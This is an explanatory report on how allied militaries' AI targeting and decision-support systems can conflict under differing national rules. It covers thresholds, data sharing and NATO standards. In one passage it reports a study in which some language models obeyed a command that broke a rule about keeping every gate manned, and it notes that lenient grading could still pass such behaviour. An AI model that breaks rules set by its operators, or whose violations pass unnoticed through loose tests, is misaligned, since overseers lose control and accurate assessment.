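# When Allied Militaries' AI Systems Must Work Together: Conflicting Rules, Objectives and Values

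## Allied forces, national rules and the software that applies them

When several countries fight as a coalition, they pool aircraft, ships, troops and plans, but each government keeps final authority over what its own forces may do. Armed forces now also use software for much of the work of finding and ranking targets, and for some of the work of attacking them. Each country builds or buys that software and authorises it under its own doctrine and rules on the use of force. Two such systems can each do exactly what their governments want and still fail when they operate together. For example, each may leave an incoming drone for the other to stop, or one may send the other a target that the other's government has forbidden its forces to strike.

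Little public information exists about allied AI systems failing this way in combat. Most documented cases of allies hindering each other involve human decisions or older automation. These cases are evidence of how coalitions work, but they apply to AI only by analogy.

### Who decides whether to fire

Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against whom a military may use force. They reflect politics as well as law. A government may forbid its pilots to do something that the law of war permits, because it fears escalation or a backlash at home. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL) publishes a handbook on rules of engagement that any country or group of countries can use, and says the use of such rules is growing along with political control over force.

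Even after a coalition agrees on common rules, each government can further limit what its own forces may do. These limits are called national caveats. In *NATO at War* (2014), the opening chapter of a book on Afghanistan, the political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman describe caveats as one of the freedoms NATO leaves its members. The allies also decide by consensus, may stay out of an operation, and contribute forces voluntarily. In Afghanistan, some governments restricted where their troops could go and which weapons they could use. Another common caveat requires the senior national officer to get permission from home before joining any new operation. In *Comparing Caveats*, Saideman and Auerswald concluded that these limits made the alliance less effective in Afghanistan and caused resentment within it.

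Governments have strong reasons to keep national caveats. Rafael Loss of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said in Tidey's *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?* (2025) that caveats are sovereign decisions of the highest sort because they concern citizens dying or killing in NATO's name. Caveats can also protect civilians. Countries with little direct stake in a mission tend to accept less risk of every kind, and Defense One's *In Coalition Ops, Civilian Protections Are Only as Strong as the Weakest* (2019) counts the resulting restrictions among the useful tools for limiting civilian harm. Simply abolishing caveats would therefore take away some of that protection.

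In air defence, for example, one ally may let its pilots shoot down an object on radar readings alone, while another may require visual confirmation first, as Tidey reports. A programmer could easily write either rule into an air-defence system, but the two systems would then reach different decisions about any object that radar detects but a pilot cannot see.

Rules of engagement normally preserve the right of self-defence, so a soldier under attack need not wait for permission to respond. Allies disagree about when that right begins. Under United States rules, a unit may respond to hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. Some allies apply a stricter test, requiring that an attack be under way or about to start. Crews from two navies watching the same speedboat approach may therefore be lawfully allowed to fire at different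 times.

In air campaigns, a central headquarters under US leadership assigns targets to jets from many countries, but each jet's own country must also approve the strike. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Saugmann, 2019) describes how the national teams that handle these approvals developed over two decades of interventions by NATO and US-led groups. Each team is led by a red card holder, a national officer who can refuse a mission on the country's behalf. Lawyers and intelligence specialists help the officer work out whether the law and the national mandate allow the strike, whether the country wants to carry it out, and whether it has suitable weapons available. So a country can refuse a lawful strike. It can also approve one that goes badly wrong, as the Dutch did at Hawija, Iraq, in 2015. The procedure depends on a person having enough time to review the strike.

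NATO has recently centralised some of this authority. European Pravda's *ЗМІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news item relaying reporting by Politico, described allies complaining in June 2026 of a patchwork of rules, and a proposal to let NATO's supreme commander in Europe, the US general Alexus Grynkewich, move equipment around the alliance and set its readiness without formal approval each time. At the Ankara summit in July, the allies agreed to turn Baltic Air Policing, the patrols that allied jets have flown over Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania since 2004, into an air defence mission. According to European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026), the new mandate includes authority to destroy objects that threaten Baltic airspace. Grosswald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* adds that the authority to engage passes from national capitals to the supreme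 commander's chain of command, though nations may still attach caveats to their own jets. The mission had opened fire only twice in 22 years, both times on stray drones in May and June 2026, so there is almost no experience of how the new arrangement works under pressure.

### What it takes to act together

Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces and systems to act together effectively. NATO divides it into technical, procedural and human dimensions, and *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example of failure in each. A technical failure occurs when French observers send an enemy unit's position in a format that Spanish artillery cannot use, and the guns miss or hit friendly troops. Procedures fail when allies have different expectations about who can authorise or forbid a strike, so that someone wrongly blocks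 an operation or lets it proceed without proper authority. The human dimension covers language, trust and habits that outsiders rarely notice, such as whether a junior officer may question an order.

*Technology and Trust* (Posey and Stenzel, 2024) adds an informational dimension, which covers the integrity of data, the standards for its format and vocabulary, and the channels that carry it. Machine learning depends most on this dimension. The two officers point out that national caveats also apply to data. A country may refuse to share certain data even though the refusal makes the coalition less effective, and they expect any common cloud to need "gates" that hold some data back. A system may therefore fail because it lacks a fact that an ally withheld as a matter of policy, which makes it difficult to say whether information or rules caused the failure.

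NATO grades interoperability from 0 to 3. At level 0, forces cannot work together. At level 1, they pursue a common goal in the same area but interact little. At level 2, they have similar or complementary procedures and face no prohibitive barriers, and at level 3 they share networks, procedures and language. Deni and colleagues think level 1 may be enough for disaster relief in a quiet area, but assume that the multinational battlegroups on NATO's eastern flank need level 3. Countries commit to common practice through standardisation agreements, and Posey and Stenzel counted 1,149 of these on the responsible office's website. NATO has also begun to write standards for AI. After decades of this work, the alliance still cannot fully measure its own interoperability. Many of the available tools mainly measure the technical dimension, because it is the easiest to score.

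People make up for many of the gaps between allied forces. A liaison officer can ask what an ally means by "hostile", and Deni and colleagues note that relationships between allied personnel compensate for poor equipment and mismatched procedures. Two programs exchanging radar tracks have no similar way to clarify a term unless someone has built one.

### Software that advises and machines that act

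A decision-support system is software that detects, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. An autonomous system is a machine that carries out some functions, such as navigation or target selection, without a person directing each step. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg draws much the same line between AI that analyses and AI that operates vehicles. His example of analysis is Project Maven, in which the US Defense Department uses machine learning to speed up the study of drone video. The software picks out objects of interest, and people decide what to do about them. For machines that act, he cites a 2017 experiment in which the US Naval Postgraduate School and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew swarms of autonomous drones against each other in simulated combat.

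The word "formally" matters in the first definition because an officer's approval adds little if a program has found the target, chosen the weapon and left the officer a few seconds to object. An autonomous drone, on the other hand, may steer itself and still wait for a human order to fire. For a coalition, the practical difference is where a clash between national rules first appears. An officer using decision support may see two conflicting recommendations on a screen, but with autonomous systems the first sign may be what the machines do.

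### Faithful to whom?

Writers on AI use "alignment" broadly, for systems that do what is good, and narrowly, for systems that do what a particular party wants. The narrow sense is the useful one for coalitions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls a system aligned if it acts according to the values and preferences of its principal, the person, force or government on whose behalf it acts. A targeting program that applies Dutch rules exactly is aligned with the Dutch government, even if a Polish or American officer disagrees with those rules. The definition is harder to apply to a national jet under allied command, because the jet serves two principals at once.

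Alignment in this sense says nothing about how two systems will behave side by side. Hammond and colleagues go so far as to argue that capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can still produce disastrous outcomes together. They sort failures of cooperation by whether the agents' goals are the same. (They also discuss collusion, where agents cooperate when nobody wants them to, which matters less for allies.)

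Miscoordination here means that agents share a goal and still fail to reach it. Agents share a goal in this strict sense only if they rank all outcomes identically. Even then, they can fail if they follow different plans, each of which would work if everyone followed it. Driving on the left or the right is safe, for example, provided that everyone uses the same side. Suppose two allied missile batteries can both reach an incoming drone, and their governments do not mind which one fires. Without a convention, both may fire and waste a missile, or each may leave the drone to the other. Almost any rule for deciding which one fires would prevent this, as long as both batteries follow it.

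Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on the driving case. They fine-tuned one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. GPT-4 Vision described each road scene, and the two fine-tuned models then chose their actions. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), typically by not clearing a path, while copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The design nearly guaranteed this result, since the researchers taught the models incompatible habits, and the models are now several generations old. The experiment is still relevant to allies because it shows that training each model to follow its own country's rules can make the pair perform worse together.

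Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, except where decisions must be made in a split second or communication is impractical. Combat often meets both conditions, because warnings are short and radios may be jammed.

The researchers define conflict as a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, whether or not they are hostile. It covers any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Suppose the drone is over a village, and one government would accept falling debris there to protect a power station, but its ally would not. If the ally's battery holds fire because its government truly prefers that, the two governments disagree, but the outcome may well lie on the frontier. The same applies to a red card.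 Now suppose both governments would have been content to let a third ally's jet take the shot further out, over the sea, but nobody arranged it because neither system could signal its limits. Both governments are worse off than they needed to be, so this is conflict in the technical sense. The researchers also warn that when goals differ, more capable agents may make outcomes worse.

The two kinds of failure can look the same from outside. The ally that demands visual confirmation before a shoot-down may do so only because its air force trained that way, in which case it could easily switch to radar. Or its government may care more than its neighbours do about the chance of hitting an airliner. The rule then reflects a value, and adopting a common data format won't change it.

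### An early warning about speed and trust

Lin-Greenberg described the problem for alliances in 2020, before large language models reached military staffs. His operational argument is that some allies will have military AI and others will not, so the work will fall on the better equipped, as it did in the air war over Kosovo in 1999, when many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons. Public opinion may widen the gap. In a survey he cites, 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. He suggests that a host government might refuse to let an ally use them from its territory.

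Allies usually share finished intelligence reports, which hide how the information was collected. AI systems need raw images and signals in bulk, and these can expose what a country's sensors can and cannot do. Sharing data also means that an enemy who corrupts the least protected ally's data may mislead systems across the coalition.

Faster warfare also leaves allies less time to talk, which is how they reach common positions. In a US exercise that Lin-Greenberg describes, a space sensor detected a simulated enemy ship but couldn't identify it. The network sent another sensor to look, then used AI to choose a destroyer to attack it. This saves time for a single country, but a coalition has to fit several national approvals into the time left. Allies may also differ in how much they trust the AI's output. In a 2018 survey, 43% of Turks and 40% of Poles said they trusted AI, compared with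 25% of Americans, 21% of Canadians and 13% of Japanese. The survey measured public opinion, so it is weak evidence of what officers who have worked with a particular system think.

Lin-Greenberg thinks the difficulty has precedents and can be eased. In 1978 NATO's analysts cut their estimate of the warning before a Soviet attack from 30 days to 14, which left allied leaders four days to decide instead of a week. The alliance responded by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures on their own. It later considered similar delegation for missile defence, because interceptions leave no time for political consultation. Lin-Greenberg thinks such advance permission could also help with AI, alongside data-sharing agreements and common standards. He concedes, though, that junior commanders might then use force in ways their governments do not want.

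He argues from history and forecasts, since in 2020 he had no allied AI failures to study. Parts of his argument have held up well. The Ankara decision on Baltic air defence, for example, follows the same idea of giving commanders authority in advance. But he worries mostly about allies who lack AI, cannot share data or do not trust the output, and says much less about allies whose systems all work but apply different rules.

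Governments and researchers have proposed five remedies: common standards, one shared system, human command with national vetoes, agents that adapt to unfamiliar partners, and agreed procedures for when allies' aims really conflict. Supporters of these remedies disagree about whether failures come from missing information or from different rules. Better data would fix only the failures caused by missing information. They also disagree about whether people can check a machine's output in the time available, and whether governments' policies will stay similar enough for any common arrangement to last.

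## How national rules become conflicting machine behaviour

Lawyers and commanders write a government's rules on the use of force. Programmers, data labellers and staff officers then translate them piece by piece into a value specification, meaning the objectives, penalties, thresholds and prohibitions that define acceptable behaviour for a system. Some of these people know they are setting policy, but others, such as a contractor who labels drone images, may think they are only describing the pictures.

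### Where doctrine enters

Many recognition systems learn from examples that people have labelled, so they reproduce the labellers' idea of a threat. In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) imagine developers who teach a system to classify groups of armed men as targets, although in some places men with rifles may be hunting or celebrating. Developers also rely on proxies, which are measurable signs of something they cannot measure directly. Bruun and Bo give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, even though many migrant workers use them. The risk is greatest when enemy fighters wear no uniform, because developers have to guess from behaviour. An army that has spent twenty years fighting insurgents will probably guess differently from one that has trained to stop tanks.

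Blanchard and Bruun (2024) point out in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* that other choices enter through the training objective, which the software is trained to improve, and the performance metrics, which developers use to judge it. One air force may penalise a detector mainly for missing enemy vehicles, and another mainly for false alarms. Their detectors could then respond differently to the same image, even if both were trained on identical photographs and labels.

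A formula can contain a value judgement that is easy to miss. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes a way to weight ethical considerations automatically when a computer simulates more plans than any commander could review. It starts from the idea that a consideration deserves more weight when it does more to tell the plans apart, so casualties should count for less if they stay high in every scenario. A commander might think casualties matter most in exactly that case, even though the weighting makes sense statistically. The method assumes that the commander has approved the underlying measures beforehand, but an ally who received only the final ranking would not know what that commander had approved.

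Programmers can also write rules directly into a system. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an assistant that would store rules of engagement in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and show soldiers which actions the rules allow. The graph must also list the objects that sensors are likely to detect and link each one to the rules. Somebody must decide, for instance, whether a pickup truck with an empty gun mount counts as an "armed vehicle", and two countries with the same written rule could classify it differently.

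Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) published a complete rule set of this kind in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*. They used small language models to direct simulated drones and ground robots around a checkpoint with four gates. Their thirty rules include prohibitions that no operator may override, such as a ban on lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. However, the software gives the language model only the three rules whose wording best matches the command. The same model then checks the result in a second pass, but whether a prohibition takes effect in such a system still depends partly on whether the search finds it.

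In a test by Solanki and colleagues, one command was to send everything to the east gate at once, which broke a rule that every gate must keep at least one machine. Some models obeyed and left the other gates empty. Strict marking counted this as a failure, but looser marking could still pass a mission that met the overall monitoring goals. Doctrine therefore also affects testing. Two armies could buy the same product, mark it differently, and approve different behaviour.

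Default actions matter most when nobody is available to correct the machine. Under the checkpoint rules, ambiguous intent leads to defensive monitoring, and machines with poor communications get no critical tasks. Another military could reasonably choose different defaults. Suppose one ally's drones fly home when they lose contact, while another's continue with their last approved task. If an enemy jams a patrol that includes both, the first ally's drones will leave and the second's will continue with a plan that required the whole patrol.

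### A planning tool with an army's habits

Military software contained national doctrine long before language models. CADET, a planning aid whose development began in 1996, used rules written by people to turn a commander's sketch of an operation into a schedule of up to hundreds of tasks, with predicted enemy reactions and losses. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) proposed it for coalitions, although its model of military tasks was specific to the US Army.

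CADET's American assumptions affected its casualty forecasts as well as its list of units and weapons. When a published method for forecasting losses gave results that users did not expect, the developers changed its equations to match the estimates of serving and retired American officers. An ally with different experience might have forecast different losses from the same plan, and so chosen another.

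The developers had to define even the start of an attack, which could be when a unit sets off, enters the area, or first strikes the enemy. They gave each type of task an "anchor point" that marked its start. For seizing terrain, it was the first movement inside the area, and for closing with the enemy, it was the first attack on a target. Ground and colleagues expected officers from other countries to have different notions of when a task starts. Two national versions of the tool could therefore both schedule an attack for 06:00 but send their troops into contact at different times, even with no fault in either program.

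In one experiment, nine serving US officers graded plans for five scenarios without knowing which came from the planning software CADET and which from human staffs. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the human plans averaged 4.4. Each CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, compared with 16 for a human one. This is good evidence that the tool could match American planning, but the judges came from the military whose doctrine it contained, so the experiment did not test whether allied officers would have liked the plans.

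CADET's developers proposed to solve this by giving each unit in a plan its own doctrine and rules of engagement, which officers could enter in the field without a programmer. This would make national differences visible to the planner. CADET was still a single-user tool at the time, so the multinational version remained a proposal. Newer designs also start from doctrine. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a South Korean proposal, Park, Shim and Kim match current AI techniques to the steps of published military planning procedures, which they say earlier research neglected.

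### One contact, two answers

A simple example shows how two systems can disagree even when both work correctly. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real country's rules. A sensor detects an unidentified contact, and a model gives a probability *p* that the contact is hostile. Let *W* be the loss from a wrong engagement (an attack on something that was not hostile) and *M* the loss from a missed threat. Correct decisions have zero loss.

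If the system engages, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it holds fire, the expected cost is *pM*. Engaging is cheaper only when

(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*

Adding *pW* to both sides gives *W* < *p*(*W* + *M*), and therefore

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

This is a standard result in machine learning, which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits to Elkan. The threshold depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other. If a wrong engagement is 4 times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.80. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. The 4-to-1 case also appears in *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of how to make such probabilities reliable.

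Suppose a permissive ally uses a ratio of 4, a strict ally uses 19, and both score the same contact at 0.90.

| | Permissive ally | Strict ally |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed threat | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a wrong engagement | 4 | 19 |
| Threshold | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Expected cost of engaging at 0.90 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Expected cost of holding fire at 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Recommendation | Engage | Hold fire |

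The two systems agree on every fact about the contact but give opposite answers. Neither country would find a fault by testing its system against its own rules.

The US military was considering this kind of rule in the 1990s. In *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a study for the organisation responsible for joint air and missile defence, Ralston (1999) worked out least-cost thresholds for declaring an aircraft hostile. He wrote that the costs of error represent "subjective judgments on the part of command authorities". His thresholds depend on those costs and on how common friendly and hostile aircraft are, but not on how good the sensors are.

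Ralston also used invented figures to find the rule with the lowest total penalty for mistakes. With nine friendly aircraft for every hostile one, that rule declared only about 13% of the hostile aircraft hostile, because mistakes about friends counted so heavily. With 99 friendly aircraft for every hostile one, the rule with the lowest penalty was never to declare anything hostile. A government could therefore end up with software that never recommends firing, even though nobody had written a rule against it.

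Better sensors would still help the two allies. When Ralston added three imperfect but independent sources of information to his original four, the share of friendly aircraft wrongly declared hostile fell from about 1% to 0.2%, while the system still identified half of the hostile aircraft. Better evidence pushes scores towards 0 or 1, so fewer contacts fall between 0.80 and 0.95, where the allies disagree, but it does not settle how to treat those that do.

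### When one system hands a target to another

Suppose the permissive ally's system finds the contact, but only the strict ally has a weapon in range. The score of 0.90 clears the permissive threshold, so the system sends a message that lists the contact as hostile. If the message leaves out the score, the strict ally's software may treat the listing as confirmed and assign it a probability close to 1. That clears the strict threshold of 0.95, so the software recommends an attack. If the strict ally follows the recommendation, it fires on a contact that met only the permissive ally's threshold.

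A contact scored at 0.81 could be handled the same way. The strict ally would then fire on evidence that is wrong nearly one time in five. Human review may not catch this if the permissive ally's officer expects the strict ally to check again before firing, while the strict ally's officer assumes the checking is finished.

Two countries could adopt the same labels and still attach different probabilities to "hostile". Ralston used five labels, from "hostile" through three grades of "unknown" to "friend", and the cost figures helped to set every boundary between them. The message therefore needs to include the score itself and some account of the evidence behind it. The strict ally's system would then decline the target, and the allies would discover their disagreement before anyone fired, though they would still have to resolve it.

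### Counting the same evidence twice

Sharing scores also creates a problem. Suppose both allies' models examine the contact, and each starts from an even chance that the contact is hostile and arrives at a probability of 0.90. That means odds of 9 to 1, so each model's evidence has multiplied the odds by 9. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 9 × 9, or 81 to 1, which is a probability of 0.988, high enough that even the strict ally would engage.

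But if both models learned the same thing from the same data, the second score adds no information. The probability is still 0.90, and the strict ally should hold fire. Software that multiplies the odds will report 0.988 and recommend an attack that appears to comply fully with the strict rule.

Engineers have long known about this problem. Ralston warned that identity reports on a command network may draw on earlier observations by similar sensors, and so may not be independent of a local reading. The 2009 edition of *STANAG 4162*, NATO's standard for combining identification data, included a chapter on dependencies between sources. When a report gains false weight as it circulates through a network, researchers call it "data incest", a term that appears in *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019).

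The allies may share a prior belief rather than sensor data. *Bayesian data fusion with shared priors* (2022) deals with cases where a central computer counts such a belief more than once. Suppose an intelligence briefing has already persuaded both allies that the odds of hostility are 6 to 1. Each ally's own sensor then raises the odds by half, to 9 to 1. The sensors are independent, so the correct combined odds are 6 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 13.5 to 1, a probability of 0.931. If the software instead multiplies the two final odds as if each ally had started from even odds, it counts the briefing twice and again gets 0.988, so the strict ally would fire.

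One remedy is to track the origin of every piece of information and remove whatever the parties have in common. This allows an exact answer, but it requires records that a country may not want to share. Another is covariance intersection, which *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes as assuming the greatest possible correlation between incoming estimates. Combining the two scores of 0.90 this cautiously would leave the result at 0.90, but genuine confirmation from an ally would also count for little.

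The best evidence on how often separately built models would make the same mistakes comes from language models answering ordinary questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong on one collection of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

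Buying from different suppliers may reduce the overlap, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more agreement on errors between models from the same developer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models estimate quantities and found that their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme cases. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than across families. None of these experiments involved radar or target recognition. National militaries may train models on secret data that their allies have never seen, which could make the models' errors more independent. Still, two countries should not treat agreement between their models as independent confirmation just because different companies built them.

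### Scores that mislead in a partner's conditions

The threshold rule also requires calibrated scores. A model is calibrated if, among all the contacts it scores at 0.95, about 95% are hostile. Suppose the strict ally's model meets this standard at home, but in its partner's sector only 85% of such contacts are hostile. The system will still engage contacts that score just above 0.95, but three in twenty of those engagements will be wrong instead of one. The strict ally treats a wrongful engagement as 19 times as bad as failing to engage a hostile contact, so engaging now has an expected loss of 0.15 × 19, or 2.85, while holding fire has an expected loss of 0.85.

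The permissive ally's threshold is 0.80, so firing at a true probability of 0.85 would still comply with its rule. The same faulty score therefore causes the strict ally to break its own rule but does not change the permissive ally's decision. An investigation that checked only whether the two systems agreed would miss the error, because both recommended engagement.

Moving a system to a new place can cause such a fault. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a threat-detection tool that was trained on rural data and may be inaccurate in a city. A different mix of aircraft can also cause it, even if the sensors work perfectly. In Ralston's example, there are nine friendly aircraft for every hostile one, and readings that just meet his threshold for "hostile" mean a 0.90 probability that the aircraft is hostile. In a sector with 99 friendly aircraft for every hostile one, the same readings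 mean a probability of only 0.45, but a system that still assumed the nine-to-one ratio would report 0.90.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that fixed cost thresholds cannot guarantee error rates when scores are overconfident. It also criticises the traditional approach for forcing an answer in every case. An option to abstain would let an uncertain system pass the contact to a person. However, Ralston found that if he limited each kind of identification error to 1%, his hypothetical sensors gave no answer much of the time. In a fast attack, frequent abstention may leave more contacts than people can examine, and the default action then applies to the rest.

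### Which failures data can cure

Miscalibration is the easiest of these failures to correct with data. The allies can compare the scores given to contacts in the partner's area with what those contacts turned out to be, then adjust the scores. This requires enough confirmed cases, which the partner has to share. A drawback, according to Bruun and Bo, is that collecting data that represent a local population well may require more surveillance of that population.

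Double counting also results from missing information, because the allies would combine the scores correctly if they knew where each one came from. National caveats on data may prevent them from sharing that information, so the technical fix can still depend on a political decision. The handover failure also begins with missing information, but even when the score arrives with the target, the allies still disagree over whether 0.90 is enough.

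Part of that disagreement may be factual. Ralston included the enemy's likely payload, the vulnerability of its targets and the strength of local defences among the factors that determine how much harm a missed threat would do. Allies who set different ratios because they expect different damage could narrow the gap by comparing evidence, but more evidence will not bring their thresholds together if they expect the same damage and still value the outcomes differently.

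*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents medical triage emergencies that often have no right answer. Here too, the choice that counts as correct depends on which attribute the researchers have asked the model to follow, such as fairness or willingness to take risks. A later tool, *ALIGN* (2025), lets users set such attributes and compare the outputs of two configurations. In one of its cases, the model must choose whom to treat when the more seriously injured person is a thief. Allies could use a similar comparison to find where their specifications diverge before an operation, though it would not show which specification they should adopt.

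*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) distinguishes three sources of misalignment: badly specified objectives, missing information, and differences between principals. LaCroix argues that managing misalignment is a task for institutions more than for engineers. The three-way distinction fits the example, but real cases will not always have a single source. A label such as "hostile" may combine an observation that better images could correct with a judgement about who counts as an enemy.

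Some governments may also refuse to reduce a decision to costs and probabilities. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns against practices that "substitute probabilistic outputs for qualitative judgments" that the law requires. One reason for concern is that, under the threshold rule, a tenfold rise in the cost of a missed threat lowers the strict ally's threshold from 0.95 to about 0.66, so its system will fire on much weaker evidence. A government that wants a limit to hold however great the threat has to write it as a prohibition. An ally that treats the same limit as a cost may cross it when the threat is great enough, and adjusting the first government's costs cannot make the two rules equivalent.

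## The case for common standards and documentation

Two allies have to know about a difference between their systems before they can deal with it. Under common standards, the first of the five remedies, each country would describe its models and their output in a form the others can read. The permissive ally's message would then include the score of 0.90 and a description of the evidence, as well as the word "hostile".

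Maj. Gen. Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who is NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, argued for common standards in May 2026 at a Colorado conference on intelligence from maps and satellite images. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* describes his main example, a hypothetical in which two NATO members have each trained a national AI model on their own images, labelled by their own conventions and chosen to suit their own priorities. Both countries send reports to the same NATO commander, and the reports contradict each other. Lynch asked which one the commander should use, on what basis and with what confidence.

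He said no country could solve this alone. Allies would have to agree on how to train and document models, how to attribute reports made with AI's help, and what level of confidence is good enough for which purpose. He is optimistic mainly because they have done similar work before. NATO has decades of common standards for air defence, maritime awareness and data formats, and Wentling (2026), in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*, quotes him as saying that "NATO is quite good at governance". But he worries about timing, and expects the next three years to decide whether the rules for AI are in place before the technology has moved beyond them.

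Lynch said AI already shortens the time between taking an image and having something a commander can act on. But he thinks the allies' path to an advantage "runs primarily through governance, not necessarily through additional capability". His scenario supports this, because a more accurate model from either country would help the commander only if there were some way to tell that it was more accurate.

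The two press accounts differ on what he asked for. Wentling paraphrases him as wanting one common AI model and interface, while Breaking Defense quotes him as asking for "common AI model documentation". The quotation fits the rest of the speech better. A common model would replace the national ones, whereas common documentation lets each country keep its own model, data and rules, which is much of its appeal to governments that guard all three.

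Older military standards are a better guide to the form of a message between AI systems than to how much anyone should rely on it. Allied aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that queries an aircraft and recognises a coded reply from a friendly one. It works across borders because everyone uses the same codes. NATO also standardised how to combine uncertain evidence about identity, in STANAG 4162, so sharing probabilities is not new. But a valid IFF reply has one agreed meaning that stays the same for years, whereas developers may retrain an AI model every few weeks, after which a score of 0.90 may be right more or less often than before.

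### Standards for drones and networks

NATO's oldest work in this area deals with how systems connect. STANAG 4586 sets common interfaces between unmanned aircraft and the ground stations that control them, with five levels of control. At the first level, an ally receives the drone's pictures second-hand, and at the second, directly. At the third, the ally also operates the camera or other payload, at the fourth it flies the aircraft, and at the fifth it can also launch and land the aircraft. If both countries have implemented the higher levels, a Spanish crew could take over an Italian drone in mid-flight.

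The standard does not settle what the drone's software will recognise as a tank, or whose rules apply once the Spanish crew has control. If the Italian developers had built in a prohibition that Spain does not share, the Spanish crew might learn of it only when the drone failed to carry out an order.

Federated Mission Networking does a similar job for whole headquarters. It grew out of the war in Afghanistan, where allies began with separate national networks and had to join them together during the fighting. Participants now agree on technical specifications in advance, in successive versions called spirals, so that they can assemble a network for an operation out of national parts. This lets one country's system send a message to another's and both display it on the same map, but it doesn't settle how far the recipient should trust the message.

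Allies test these connections at CWIX, an annual exercise in Poland where engineers link national systems and look for faults. NATO also tests software in larger exercises such as STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026, which tested the AI platform that NATO's own headquarters share, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*. Exercises are the best available check on whether equipment works as documented. To catch the failure in Lynch's scenario, though, the organisers would have to give two national models the same scenes and compare the answers. A test of whether reports arrive intact would miss it, because two contradictory reports can both arrive intact.

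NATO added to this layer in November 2026 with a strategy for 5G, 6G and satellite communications, which NATO (2026) describes as helping to combine data from counter-drone sensors and improve AI-based command. A day earlier, in İzmir, it had launched a marketplace with the US Space Force to speed up purchases of commercial data, products and services (NATO, 2026). The marketplace addresses one of Lynch's complaints, that commercial data reaches NATO's intelligence systems mostly through "exceptions and workarounds". If allies bought the same images, they would have one less reason to disagree, but agreement between their models would also be weaker evidence that the models were right.

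### Principles, plans and an unfinished certificate

NATO's defence ministers endorsed its first AI strategy in October 2021. In it, NATO and its members committed themselves to six principles of responsible use:

- lawfulness, under both national and international law
- responsibility and accountability, with clear human responsibility
- explainability and traceability, including reviewable sources and procedures
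- reliability, meaning well-defined uses and testing within those uses
- governability, including the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways
- bias mitigation

Traceability and reliability come closest to what Lynch wants. If a country has defined what its model is for and tested it for that purpose, it has most of the facts an ally would ask about. But the strategy lets "NATO and/or national" bodies do the checking, and it leaves existing national commitments in place. The first principle also brings national differences into the common text by requiring each system to comply with national law. Two allies could therefore follow all six principles and still set their systems to fire at different thresholds, such as 0.80 and 0.95.

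The revised strategy, which the law firm CMS dates to 2024, contains more about standards. It lists NATO's desired outcomes, which include "growing interoperability between all AI systems", assessment templates, review processes and the main elements of an alliance-wide testing system. NATO also wants allies to take "measurable steps" to build AI into their forces through its existing defence planning process, which sets targets for what each member should be able to contribute. The public text does not report how far the allies have got with these aims.

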